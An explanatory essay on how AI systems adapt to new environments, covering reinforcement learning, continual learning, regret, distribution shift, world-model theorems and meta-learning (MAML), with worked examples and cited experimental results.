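# Computers that learn and adapt to new environments: what AI has achieved and what remains unsolved

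## What does it mean for a computer to adapt without being reprogrammed?

In machine learning, a system adapts when its experience of an environment changes how it behaves there, without a programmer editing its code. The subject covers game-playing programs on levels they have never played, language models using unfamiliar software, robots in unfamiliar buildings and cars in new cities. Several research fields study this kind of adaptation. Reinforcement learning studies systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. Meta-learning studies systems that practise on many tasks to learn new ones faster, and continual learning studies systems that keep learning over a long time without losing what they learned earlier. The terms used in these fields overlap and sometimes conflict.

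An ordinary program does what its code specifies, so anyone who wants different behaviour has to change the code. A learning system has general code, and its specific behaviour depends on data that the code reads as it runs, such as numbers set by training, a log of recent events or a file of notes. When those data change, the system can behave differently even though its code stays the same.

### The basic terms

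Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in one office building and then moves it to another. The robot's *environment* is everything outside its control program that responds to the program's actions and supplies its inputs, such as corridors, lifts, doors and people. It also includes the robot's own wheels and battery, because the program cannot alter them at will and has to learn how they behave. A worn wheel is therefore a change of environment, just as a slippery floor is.

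An *observation* is what the system receives at a given moment, such as a camera image or a battery reading. An *action* is what the system does next, such as turning left or calling the lift. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for a late one. How well the reward reflects what the designers want depends on how well they choose it.

The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action from what it has observed. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines this exactly. It calls the sequence of actions and observations so far a history, h. An environment is a function e(h, a) that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. An agent is a function λ(h) that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action, so under this definition an agent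 and a policy are the same thing.

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. *Training* sets the weights by repeatedly running the network, scoring its output against a correct answer or a reward, and adjusting them slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. *Deployment* is the use of the system for its real purpose after its developer has released it.

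A model's weights usually do not change after deployment. A model whose weights stay fixed while it is in use is called a *frozen model*. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, use the term "train-then-fix" for the habit in which developers train a policy, hold it fixed in use, and retrain it when performance has dropped far enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same sequence for large language models. The developer trains the model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it, and whatever users teach it can enter the weights only through a later version.

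*Distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use, causes problems. For robots that learn in simulation, Behdin and colleagues list slight errors in simulated friction, mass and inertia, rendered images that do not look like camera images, and delays between sensing and moving. The delivery robot encounters distribution shift on its first morning, when it rolls off carpet onto polished stone.

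The shift continues after the robot moves in. Behdin and colleagues give four sources of such change, and all four can occur in the building. The robot's own actions can change its environment, for instance when staff learn its timetable and crowd the corridor to meet it. The environment can also change independently of the robot, as when builders close a stairwell. The goal can change, for instance if the manager now cares more about quiet than speed. Finally, the robot can encounter something new, such as its first fire drill.

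### Robust, adaptive and continually learning systems

A *robust* system has a fixed policy that happens to work in the new environment. If the robot always keeps right and stops for anything that moves, it may do perfectly well in the second building without learning anything there. Engineers can aim for robustness by varying floors and lighting during training. A fixed policy is often enough. Behdin and colleagues, who argue for continual learning, concede that further learning could not raise the win rate of a checkers program that has provably solved the game. Another advantage of a fixed policy is that customers get the same system the testers examined.

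An *adaptive* system changes its behaviour based on what it observes in the new place. For example, the robot finds that the lift is slow before nine and starts using the ramp. We can distinguish this from robustness by putting the system in the same situation before and after it has some experience of the building and checking whether it acts differently. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, expresses the idea as a formula. A system picks its output with probabilities p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is an internal state that holds whatever the system carries over from its past. The same x always gives the same probabilities if z never changes, but if z changes, the same view of the lift doors can lead to one action on Monday and another on Friday.

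In Abel and colleagues' definition, a policy's input is the entire history, so a robot that switches from the lift to the ramp after three long waits can be described either as changing its rule or as following a single fixed rule: take the ramp after three long waits. Both descriptions are correct. The same is true of a frozen language model, whose formula stays fixed while its input text grows. Whether such a model "really" learns depends partly on what one counts as the policy and what one counts as its input. That choice doesn't affect whether the model gets better at the job as it sees more of the building.

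A *continual learner* retains what it learns so that it can use it later. A robot that learns to use the lifts on Monday but has to start again on Tuesday is adaptive but not a continual learner. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives a more familiar example, in which someone explains a topic to a language model, opens a new conversation the next day, and finds that the model has kept nothing from the first unless it wrote notes. A continual learner also has to keep its older abilities, which the robot would need if the company moved it back. Neural networks have a known weakness here, called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new causes a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

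A model may give a better reply if it first searches through many candidate answers. This extra computation is easy to mistake for either kind of learning, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as distinct because it usually leaves the system unchanged after the query.

Writers disagree about what counts as "continual learning." Pacchiardi and colleagues count change within a single session as its lowest level. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to a model's weights and explicitly excludes chatbots that remember a user's name. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it as growing competence while the world changes, without specifying where the learning is stored. The disagreement is mostly about wording, and a buyer who hears that a product "learns continually" will find out more by asking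 how long an improvement lasts and where the product stores it.

### Where a change can be stored

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes a system after its nth experience by its weights, θₙ, and everything else it carries forward, sₙ. In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its input, changes s but not θ. Part of s is lost when a session ends, and part can be saved to disk. A system can therefore keep what it learns in the current session, in external memory or in its weights.

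**The current session.** A language model keeps the current session in its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. A change made there takes effect immediately and lasts until the session ends, though it can fade sooner. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which compares the options in detail, notes that performance can drop sharply as the text gets longer, and that summarising old material to save room permanently discards some of it. Anyone with access to the log can read the text the model has been using, and deleting a passage or starting a new session undoes the change. If the delivery robot's controller holds the recent past as internal numbers in the network, a technician can wipe them but will struggle to interpret them.

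**External memory** consists of notes, files or stored programs that the system writes and later rereads. The robot might save the line "lift B is slow before nine". The entry lasts until someone, or the system itself, removes it. A building manager can read it, correct it, or restore yesterday's version of the file. *Panini* (2026), a paper on structured memory for language models, argues for such storage mainly because people can verify, update or remove each record separately. The weak point is retrieval. A search through ten thousand notes may no longer find the useful one, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting, and outdated or contradictory notes can do harm. Deleting a note also doesn't remove what a later summary has already taken from it.

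A change to the **weights** lasts until further training overwrites it, and the system can use it without looking anything up. It may also help in other cases, so that a robot trained on one slow lift handles others better. But the developer has less control, because training spreads a lesson across a great many numbers and nobody can identify which ones hold the lesson about lift B. The developer can go back to a saved copy of the old weights, but that discards everything the system has learned since. Removing one lesson and leaving the rest is much harder. *Panini* cites work from 2022 in which edits to a model's stored knowledge began to degrade after as few as ten updates, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay compares repairing harmful patterns in weights to brain surgery that no one yet knows how to do reliably.

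Where a change is stored usually indicates how long it lasts, but there are exceptions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a method called In-place TTT (for "test-time training") that adjusts some weights for each input and resets them before the next one, so the change is stored in the weights but lasts for only one input. Working systems also combine all three kinds of adaptation. The robot may react within the session, write a note in the evening and have its weights retrained once a month. Somebody then has to decide whether the note or the weights take priority when they conflict.

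### Regret

Adaptation takes time, and during that time the system does worse than it could. *Regret* measures the loss: it is the reward a system misses by not having known the environment from the start. The simplest setting for it is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which the system picks one of several options at each step and each option has its own unknown average reward. *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms* (2025) states the regret after n steps as

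Rₙ = nQ* − (expected total reward over the n steps),

where Q* is the average reward of the best option. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) writes the same quantity as a running sum of gaps, adding at each step the difference between the best option's average and the chosen option's average. That form is easier to work by hand.

Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day and can take either the north or the south corridor. Parcels arrive on time on 40% of trips north and 90% of trips south. If each punctual delivery earns a reward of 1, the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, so each trip north adds 0.5 to the robot's regret and each trip south adds nothing. A robot that had these figures from the start would go south all ten times and deliver an average of 9 parcels on time.

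The newly arrived robot has no data on which route is better. It alternates for four deliveries (north, south, north, south), records better results going south, and goes south for the other six. Each trip north lowers the expected number of parcels delivered on time by 0.5, so two trips make a regret of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The expected total is therefore 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.0 parcels on time, one short of the 9 expected from always going south. Other robots would perform as follows over two days in the same building.

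| Robot | Regret, day 1 | Regret, day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, always north | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fixed policy, happens to go south | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive, starts afresh each morning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Continual learner | 1.0 | 0 |

Low regret in one new place is poor evidence of adaptability, because the robot that happens to go south has zero regret without having learned anything. Regret that shrinks with experience is better evidence.

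The figure of 1.0 also assumes that the four trial runs identified the better corridor, which two tries per corridor may not do. If the robot breaks ties with a coin toss, it will settle on north about one time in seven, and the six remaining trips will then add 3.0 to its regret. This raises the expected regret for the first day to about 1.4. More trials would make the mistake rarer, but half of them would be trips north, each adding 0.5. A continual learner that has drawn the wrong conclusion keeps that too, and adds 5.0 of regret a day until something makes it try the south corridor again.

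In a real building, unlike in a bandit problem, each choice affects later ones. One delivery drains the battery for the next, so a system has to be compared with the best overall policy, which is often unknown. Testers then use substitutes such as *action efficiency*, the number of actions a system needs to complete a task compared with the number people need. The researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

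### The historical order

At first, programmers tried to foresee each situation and wrote a rule for it, so a new building required new rules. Then machines learned skills one task at a time. TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon by self-play in the 1990s and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but Behdin and colleagues point out that both systems' policies were already fixed when the matches began. Researchers next trained systems to adapt, through meta-learning across many tasks. Most recently, frozen language models turned out to adapt in context, from instructions and examples in their input, an ability that *Panini* traces to work by Brown and colleagues in 2020. These stages overlap. Behdin and colleagues find proposals to blur the line between training and deployment as early as 1994, and a delivery robot on sale today might well combine a hand-written emergency stop with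 learned steering and a language model that reads door signs.

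## What skills did machines learn first, and why did the skills not carry over?

Machines learned board games first, largely for practical reasons. Gerald Tesauro, who wrote the backgammon program TD-Gammon, listed these reasons in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). Expert play is difficult, the inputs and measure of success are clear, and a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the end of the game. A program can therefore play itself many thousands of times without anyone labelling data for it. But a checkers board is the same in every game, so winning at checkers gives no evidence of how the program would do anywhere else.

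### Checkers and backgammon

The classic early case is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction, and a redundant and incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not specify how much each feature counted or whether it was good or bad.

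The program looked several moves ahead and used a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, to score the positions it could reach. Each f measured something about the board, such as the difference in pieces, and each w set how much that feature counted. The program stored the scores of positions that came up often, which saved time and let it search deeper in later games. It also adjusted the weights while playing against a stable copy of itself. When a position's score differed from the score the program found by looking further ahead, it changed the weights to reduce the difference.

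Samuel wrote that these principles applied to "many other situations", and later work supported him. But the learned weights did not carry over, since a weight for the mobility of kings has no use in backgammon, which has no kings. Even at checkers, the much improved program that Samuel described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) still could not outplay masters.

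In 1988 Richard Sutton turned the idea of learning from one's own later estimates into a general method, *temporal-difference learning*. Let V(s) be the program's estimate of the reward still to come from position s. If the program moves on to position s′ and receives reward r on the way, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α is a small step size, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The term in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one.

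If the only reward in backgammon is 1 for a win, and γ = 1, then V(s) is the estimated chance of winning. Suppose the program estimates its chance at 0.50 before a move and 0.62 after it. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position becomes 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.62 − 0.50) = 0.512. At the end of a game, the program adjusts its last estimate toward the actual result, and over many games the results come to influence the estimates for earlier positions. TD-Gammon used a variant called TD(λ), which also adjusts the estimates for positions several moves back, by smaller amounts the further back they are.

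TD-Gammon used a neural network instead of a table of positions, so each update changed weights that also affected similar positions, and the program could play well from positions it had never seen. Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (1994) that a network with random initial weights and only a raw description of the board reached a strong intermediate level through self-play. The best version also relied on input features hand-crafted from human knowledge of backgammon, and he estimated that it played at a strong master level, extremely close to the best human players.

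### One algorithm, many separately trained players

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) removed most of the game-specific preparation. Their system, the deep Q-network, learned to play each of 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. It estimated Q(s, a), the expected future reward for taking action a in situation s, and moved each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This applies the temporal-difference idea to actions. The system also stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, so it did not learn only from the most recent ones.

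The algorithm, network design and settings were the same for all 49 games, and the system reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them. But the researchers trained a fresh network for each game, so each network learned to play only one. The Breakout network could take in a frame of Pong, but it would choose its action using values it had learned for Breakout.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, which followed the same pattern at a higher level of play. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search results and the game's final outcome. Starting with only the rules, AlphaZero learned to beat leading programs in all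 three games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, which took about nine hours for chess and thirteen days for Go.

The training procedure carried over from chess to Go, but the skill did not. Running the procedure on a new game's rules or screen produced a player fitted to that game. The system adapted during training, but during a match the network's weights were fixed and the search relied on them. If the rules of chess had changed, the network would have needed to be retrained, or at least trained further.

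### Why low error in training guarantees little elsewhere

Training looks for a system with low average loss on the training data, where *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Write f(x) for the system's answer to input x, y for the correct answer, and ℓ for the loss. The expected losses in training and in use are

L_train(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the training distribution,

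L_use(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the distribution met in use.

Training reduces a system's average error on a set of examples, which is an estimate of its error on all inputs from the same distribution. If the inputs it meets in use also follow that distribution, its error in use falls too. If they don't, its error in use can be almost anything, because two systems with equal training error can give opposite answers on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

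Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section has to tell locked doors from unlocked ones, and half the doors are locked. In the first building, staff put red stickers on locked doors, and the presence or absence of a sticker is right 95% of the time about whether a door is locked. The robot can also look for the bolt, but because of glare and dirt this is right only 85% of the time. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the sticker rule has a training loss of 0.05 and the bolt rule 0.15, so training favours the sticker rule.

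In the second building, cleaners put red stickers on doors they have left open. The sticker rule is now right only 5% of the time, so its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.95, while the bolt rule's loss stays at 0.15. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a feature like the sticker, which predicts the answer in training through a connection that may not hold elsewhere. Separate test photographs from the first building would not have exposed the problem, because the sticker rule would have scored 95% on those too.

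Letting the robot use both clues doesn't help. The sticker's odds of being right in the first building are 19 to 1, and the bolt's are 17 to 3, so if the clues err independently, the sticker is right about 77% of the time when they conflict. The best rule for that building is therefore to follow the sticker in every conflict, and more photographs from there would only confirm this rule. In the second building, the sticker is right in fewer than 1% of those conflicts.

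Training on photographs from other buildings would help. If a share q of the training doors came from the second building, the sticker rule's training loss would be 0.05 + 0.9q, which equals the bolt rule's 0.15 when q is one ninth. Above that share, the bolt rule has the lower training loss. This is the simplest argument for training in varied surroundings, though it assumes that the shortcut fails in the added ones.

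### Altered Breakout and unseen levels

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested whether skill at Breakout survived small changes to the game. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The paper compared A3C, among the strongest reinforcement learners of its day, with its own system, the Schema Network. A3C learned what to do without explicitly learning to predict the game. The Schema Network learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and used them to plan. The ball and bricks behaved the same way in every version, and neither system received further training before the altered games.

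| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The scores are averages per episode, and the A3C figures come from the best two of its five training attempts. When the paddle was moved up by a few pixels, a change most human players would hardly notice, the image-only version of A3C scored close to zero.

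Kansky and colleagues do not give A3C's score on standard Breakout, so we don't know how far its score fell. They trained it on 200,000 frames, whereas Mnih and colleagues had used 50 million per game, so some of A3C's weakness may be due to too little training. The Schema Network also depended on a vision system that had already picked out the objects, although A3C did poorly even when it received similar information. The experiment is better evidence that a learned model of causes can carry over than of how badly a fully trained A3C would have done.

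Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs right past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unrestricted supply. Every agent practiced for 256 million time steps, then played unseen levels with its weights fixed. They repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by a three-layer network from the Atari work and by a deeper design called IMPALA.

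| Training levels | Atari-style, training levels | Atari-style, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unrestricted | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks scored nearly perfectly on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The new levels came from the same generator, with the same rules and mix of difficulty, so the networks failed even when the kind of environment stayed the same. An agent that sees the same 100 levels for 256 million steps can succeed partly by memorising them.

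The number of levels needed also depended on the game. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues built, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only when they trained on between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes. Standard remedies against memorising helped in CoinRun, such as covering random patches of the image and forcing occasional random actions. But a system that needs thousands of levels of one simple game to play a new level reliably learns very differently from a child. Every CoinRun level also put the coin at the far right, which researchers later used to study agents that pursue the wrong goal.

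### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Outside games, a failure to carry over can go unnoticed for years because nobody measures the results. Epic, an American medical records software company, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

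The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those (843) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. An alarm is most useful for patients with sepsis to whom clinicians have not given antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

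Distribution shift is one explanation, since the patients, the hospital's practices and the years all differed from those in Epic's data. The two evaluations may also have used different definitions of a sepsis case or of when it begins, and such estimates depend on both. The study does not separate these causes, but it shows that the developer's own figure was a poor guide to performance at this hospital.

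### Language-model agents on altered computers

Current language models adapt within a session, which the Atari and chess networks had little means of doing, so the old results do not settle how well today's systems cope with change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on terminal agents, which are language models that do jobs on a computer by typing commands. Each task consists of an instruction, a software environment and an automatic grader. The researchers changed only the environment, breaking something a successful run had relied on. For example, the folder where an agent expects to save its results might now be read-only. The job is still possible, but the agent has to discover the change for itself.

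They define the *adaptation gap* as

Δ_adapt = P_base − P_novel,

where P_base is the success rate on the original task and P_novel the rate on the altered one, with a single attempt counted each time. They averaged five attempts per task on 140 pairs of tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points, followed in brackets by the success rates on the original and the altered tasks, in per cent. The models stand in order of their gap on Endless Terminals, smallest first.

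| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
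| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |

Every model did worse on every set of altered tasks. The models still solved many of them, an average of 53.4% on Endless Terminals, so they handled change far better than the network that failed when the paddle was raised. A model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by about 5 points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but lost to it by about 12 on the altered ones.

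A model with a low success rate can't drop by many points, so the gap is best read alongside the success rates. Mistral-Large-3's gap of 14.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2 equals about two thirds of its original successes, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth of its successes.

When Singh and colleagues stated the change in the instruction, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the performance they had lost on Endless Terminals. Most of the loss therefore came from having to work out what had changed, though the models often noticed that something was wrong. In logs labelled by a language model, GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Models that adapted less well more often retried what had just failed.

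More training on unaltered tasks widened the gap between performance on the original tasks and on the altered versions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks, and its success rate on Endless Terminals rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the originals but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered versions. When altered tasks made up half of a training set of the same size, success on unfamiliar altered tasks reached 27.6%, with almost no loss on the originals. The same change in the training mix made the bolt rule prevail in the sticker example.

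It is less clear how far these figures apply elsewhere. GPT-5.5 proposed and built the alterations, and the researchers kept a pair only if GPT-5.5 could solve both versions at least once in eight attempts. That filter may favour GPT-5.5, although the changes also targeted assumptions in its own runs, which would put it at a disadvantage. Every alteration defeated the original reference solution, so the gap measures the effect of changes that matter to the job, not how often ordinary software updates cause such changes.

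### What a system must know to cope with many changes

The experiments don't rule out a training method that produces a system able to cope with new environments while knowing nothing about how they work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that under certain conditions no such system can exist. A *causal model* represents which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to calculate the effect of changing any of them. A record of what tends to occur together is not enough to calculate this. The photographs from the robot's first building show that stickers and locks are correlated, but they fit equally well with a building in which stickers cause doors to lock.

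The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision after seeing some part of its environment. A *local intervention* changes a single variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with stated probabilities. Suppose that for every mixture of local interventions σ, the agent's policy π_σ comes within δ of the best achievable expected reward:

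E[reward under π_σ] ≥ E[reward under the best policy for σ] − δ.

Then anyone with access to those policies can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. The error in the model's probabilities is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Conversely, anyone with a good enough causal model can work out low-regret policies for such shifts.

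The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent switches from one choice to another. For example, suppose a robot must choose a route before it can see whether a door is locked. A detour gains 4 points over the direct route if the door is locked and loses 1 point if it isn't. A tester tells the robot that someone has propped the door open with probability q, and that otherwise the caretaker is away. The robot takes the detour when q is small and switches to the direct route at q = 0.6. If the robot chooses optimally, the routes are equally good at that point, so 0.4 × D = 0.6 × 1, where D is the detour's advantage when the caretaker is away. That gives D = 1.5. If p is the chance that the door is locked when the caretaker is away, D also equals 4p − (1 − p), so p = 0.5.

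The tester then repeats the questions with the caretaker at work, and the robot switches at q = 0.75. The same calculation gives D = 3 and p = 0.8. The tester has found from route choices alone that the caretaker's presence raises the chance of a locked door from 50% to 80%. A robot could not have switched at the right points unless its policy contained that information.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

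- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its reward. This covers diagnosis and prediction but leaves out most robots and games. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those cases and have not proved it.
- The best policy must depend on the environment. If one fixed rule is best everywhere, an agent can follow it in ignorance.
- The result holds for almost all such tasks, with exceptions for finely tuned cases in which a variable happens to have no effect on the expected reward.
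- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables. Nobody has shown that a practical system does.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred and cannot retrain in the new environment. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment, and who must judge their risk without experimenting on them. Knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent facing unknown shifts needs at least the same knowledge. The assumption about retraining matters more for this subject, because a system that can explore may start without the knowledge and acquire it in the new environment, incurring some regret as it learns.

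The next result concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives instructions such as "reach A, then B, or else reach C". The environment must have finitely many states, every state must be reachable from every other, the agent must see the state in full, and the rules must not change. Suppose the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible for every goal with up to n steps in sequence. Then one can compute from its policy an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with

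|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.25 when n = 10 and about 0.07 when n = 100. Longer plans require more accurate knowledge because small errors about each step accumulate. An agent that only has to achieve immediate results needs no such knowledge, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its policy. They also tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

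These results bear on Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model. Their result does not require engineers to build the model in as a separate part, as Kansky and colleagues did, because an ordinary network may acquire the information implicitly. The theorem leaves open whether the network uses that information to plan. In this theorem, "world model" means a set of transition probabilities, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

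*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to agents less general than the original proof required. The link to new environments remains weaker because the 2025 theorem assumes fixed rules. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two things in a building always change together, an agent can plan perfectly there without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know which is the cause once someone interferes with one of them.

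## How can training prepare a system to adapt later?

Training can help a system learn about a new environment more quickly. Meta-learning does this by training the system on practice tasks that differ in detail but share some structure. It aims to improve how well the system performs a new task after a little experience with it.

Meta-learning uses two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the system adapts to a single task, such as finding its way around one building. In the outer loop, a training procedure measures how well the system does after adapting, averages this over many tasks, and changes the system to improve the average. The outer loop therefore uses whole tasks the way ordinary training uses single examples.

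### MAML: learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept the inner loop simple. Their method, MAML, adapts a network by gradient descent, the standard way of training one, and the outer loop only chooses the weights from which this adaptation starts. For task i with loss Lᵢ, one inner step from starting weights θ gives the adapted weights

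θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

Here ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the loss changes as each weight increases, and α is a step size. The outer step, with its own step size β, is

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ).

In each round, the procedure picks a batch of tasks and adapts a copy of the network to each task using a few examples. It measures each copy's loss on fresh data from the same task. Then it discards the copies and changes θ so that copies adapted from the new θ will do better.

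Suppose the delivery robot's steering depends on one weight, θ. On carpet the best value is 0, and the loss is L₁ = ½θ². On polished stone the best value is 10 and the same error produces nine times the loss, so L₂ = 4.5(θ − 10)². Ordinary training on both floors minimises L₁ + L₂, which gives θ = 9. With α = 0.1, one inner step removes 90% of the error on stone but only 10% of the error on carpet, because the steeper loss produces a larger step. MAML therefore starts at θ = 1, near the carpet value, and the inner step corrects most of the error on stone.

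| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one inner step |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 9 (ordinary training) | 45 | 32.85 |
| θ = 1 (MAML) | 365 | 4.05 |

MAML's starting point is much the worse of the two until the robot adapts.

Computing the outer gradient means differentiating through the inner step, which involves second derivatives of the loss. One version of MAML ignores them to save computation. In the steering example it would settle at θ = 5, but Finn and colleagues found almost no difference on real images, and the network computation ran about a third faster. They suggest that second derivatives are mostly close to zero in the type of network they used.

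The simplest test of MAML used sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and offset, and the network had to reproduce it from a few points. A network with ordinary pretraining could not adapt from five points, because its training tasks had paired the same input with different outputs. The network trained with MAML could. It could also infer the other half of the wave when all the points lay in one half of the range, so it had learned something about the shape that all the tasks shared.

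Given one example of each of five unfamiliar classes, the MAML network sorted new photographs into those classes with 48.7% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning and 20% for guessing. Simulated robots trained with MAML also learned to run in a new direction or at a new speed within two or three updates, each based on 20 or 40 practice runs.

### A frozen network that learns

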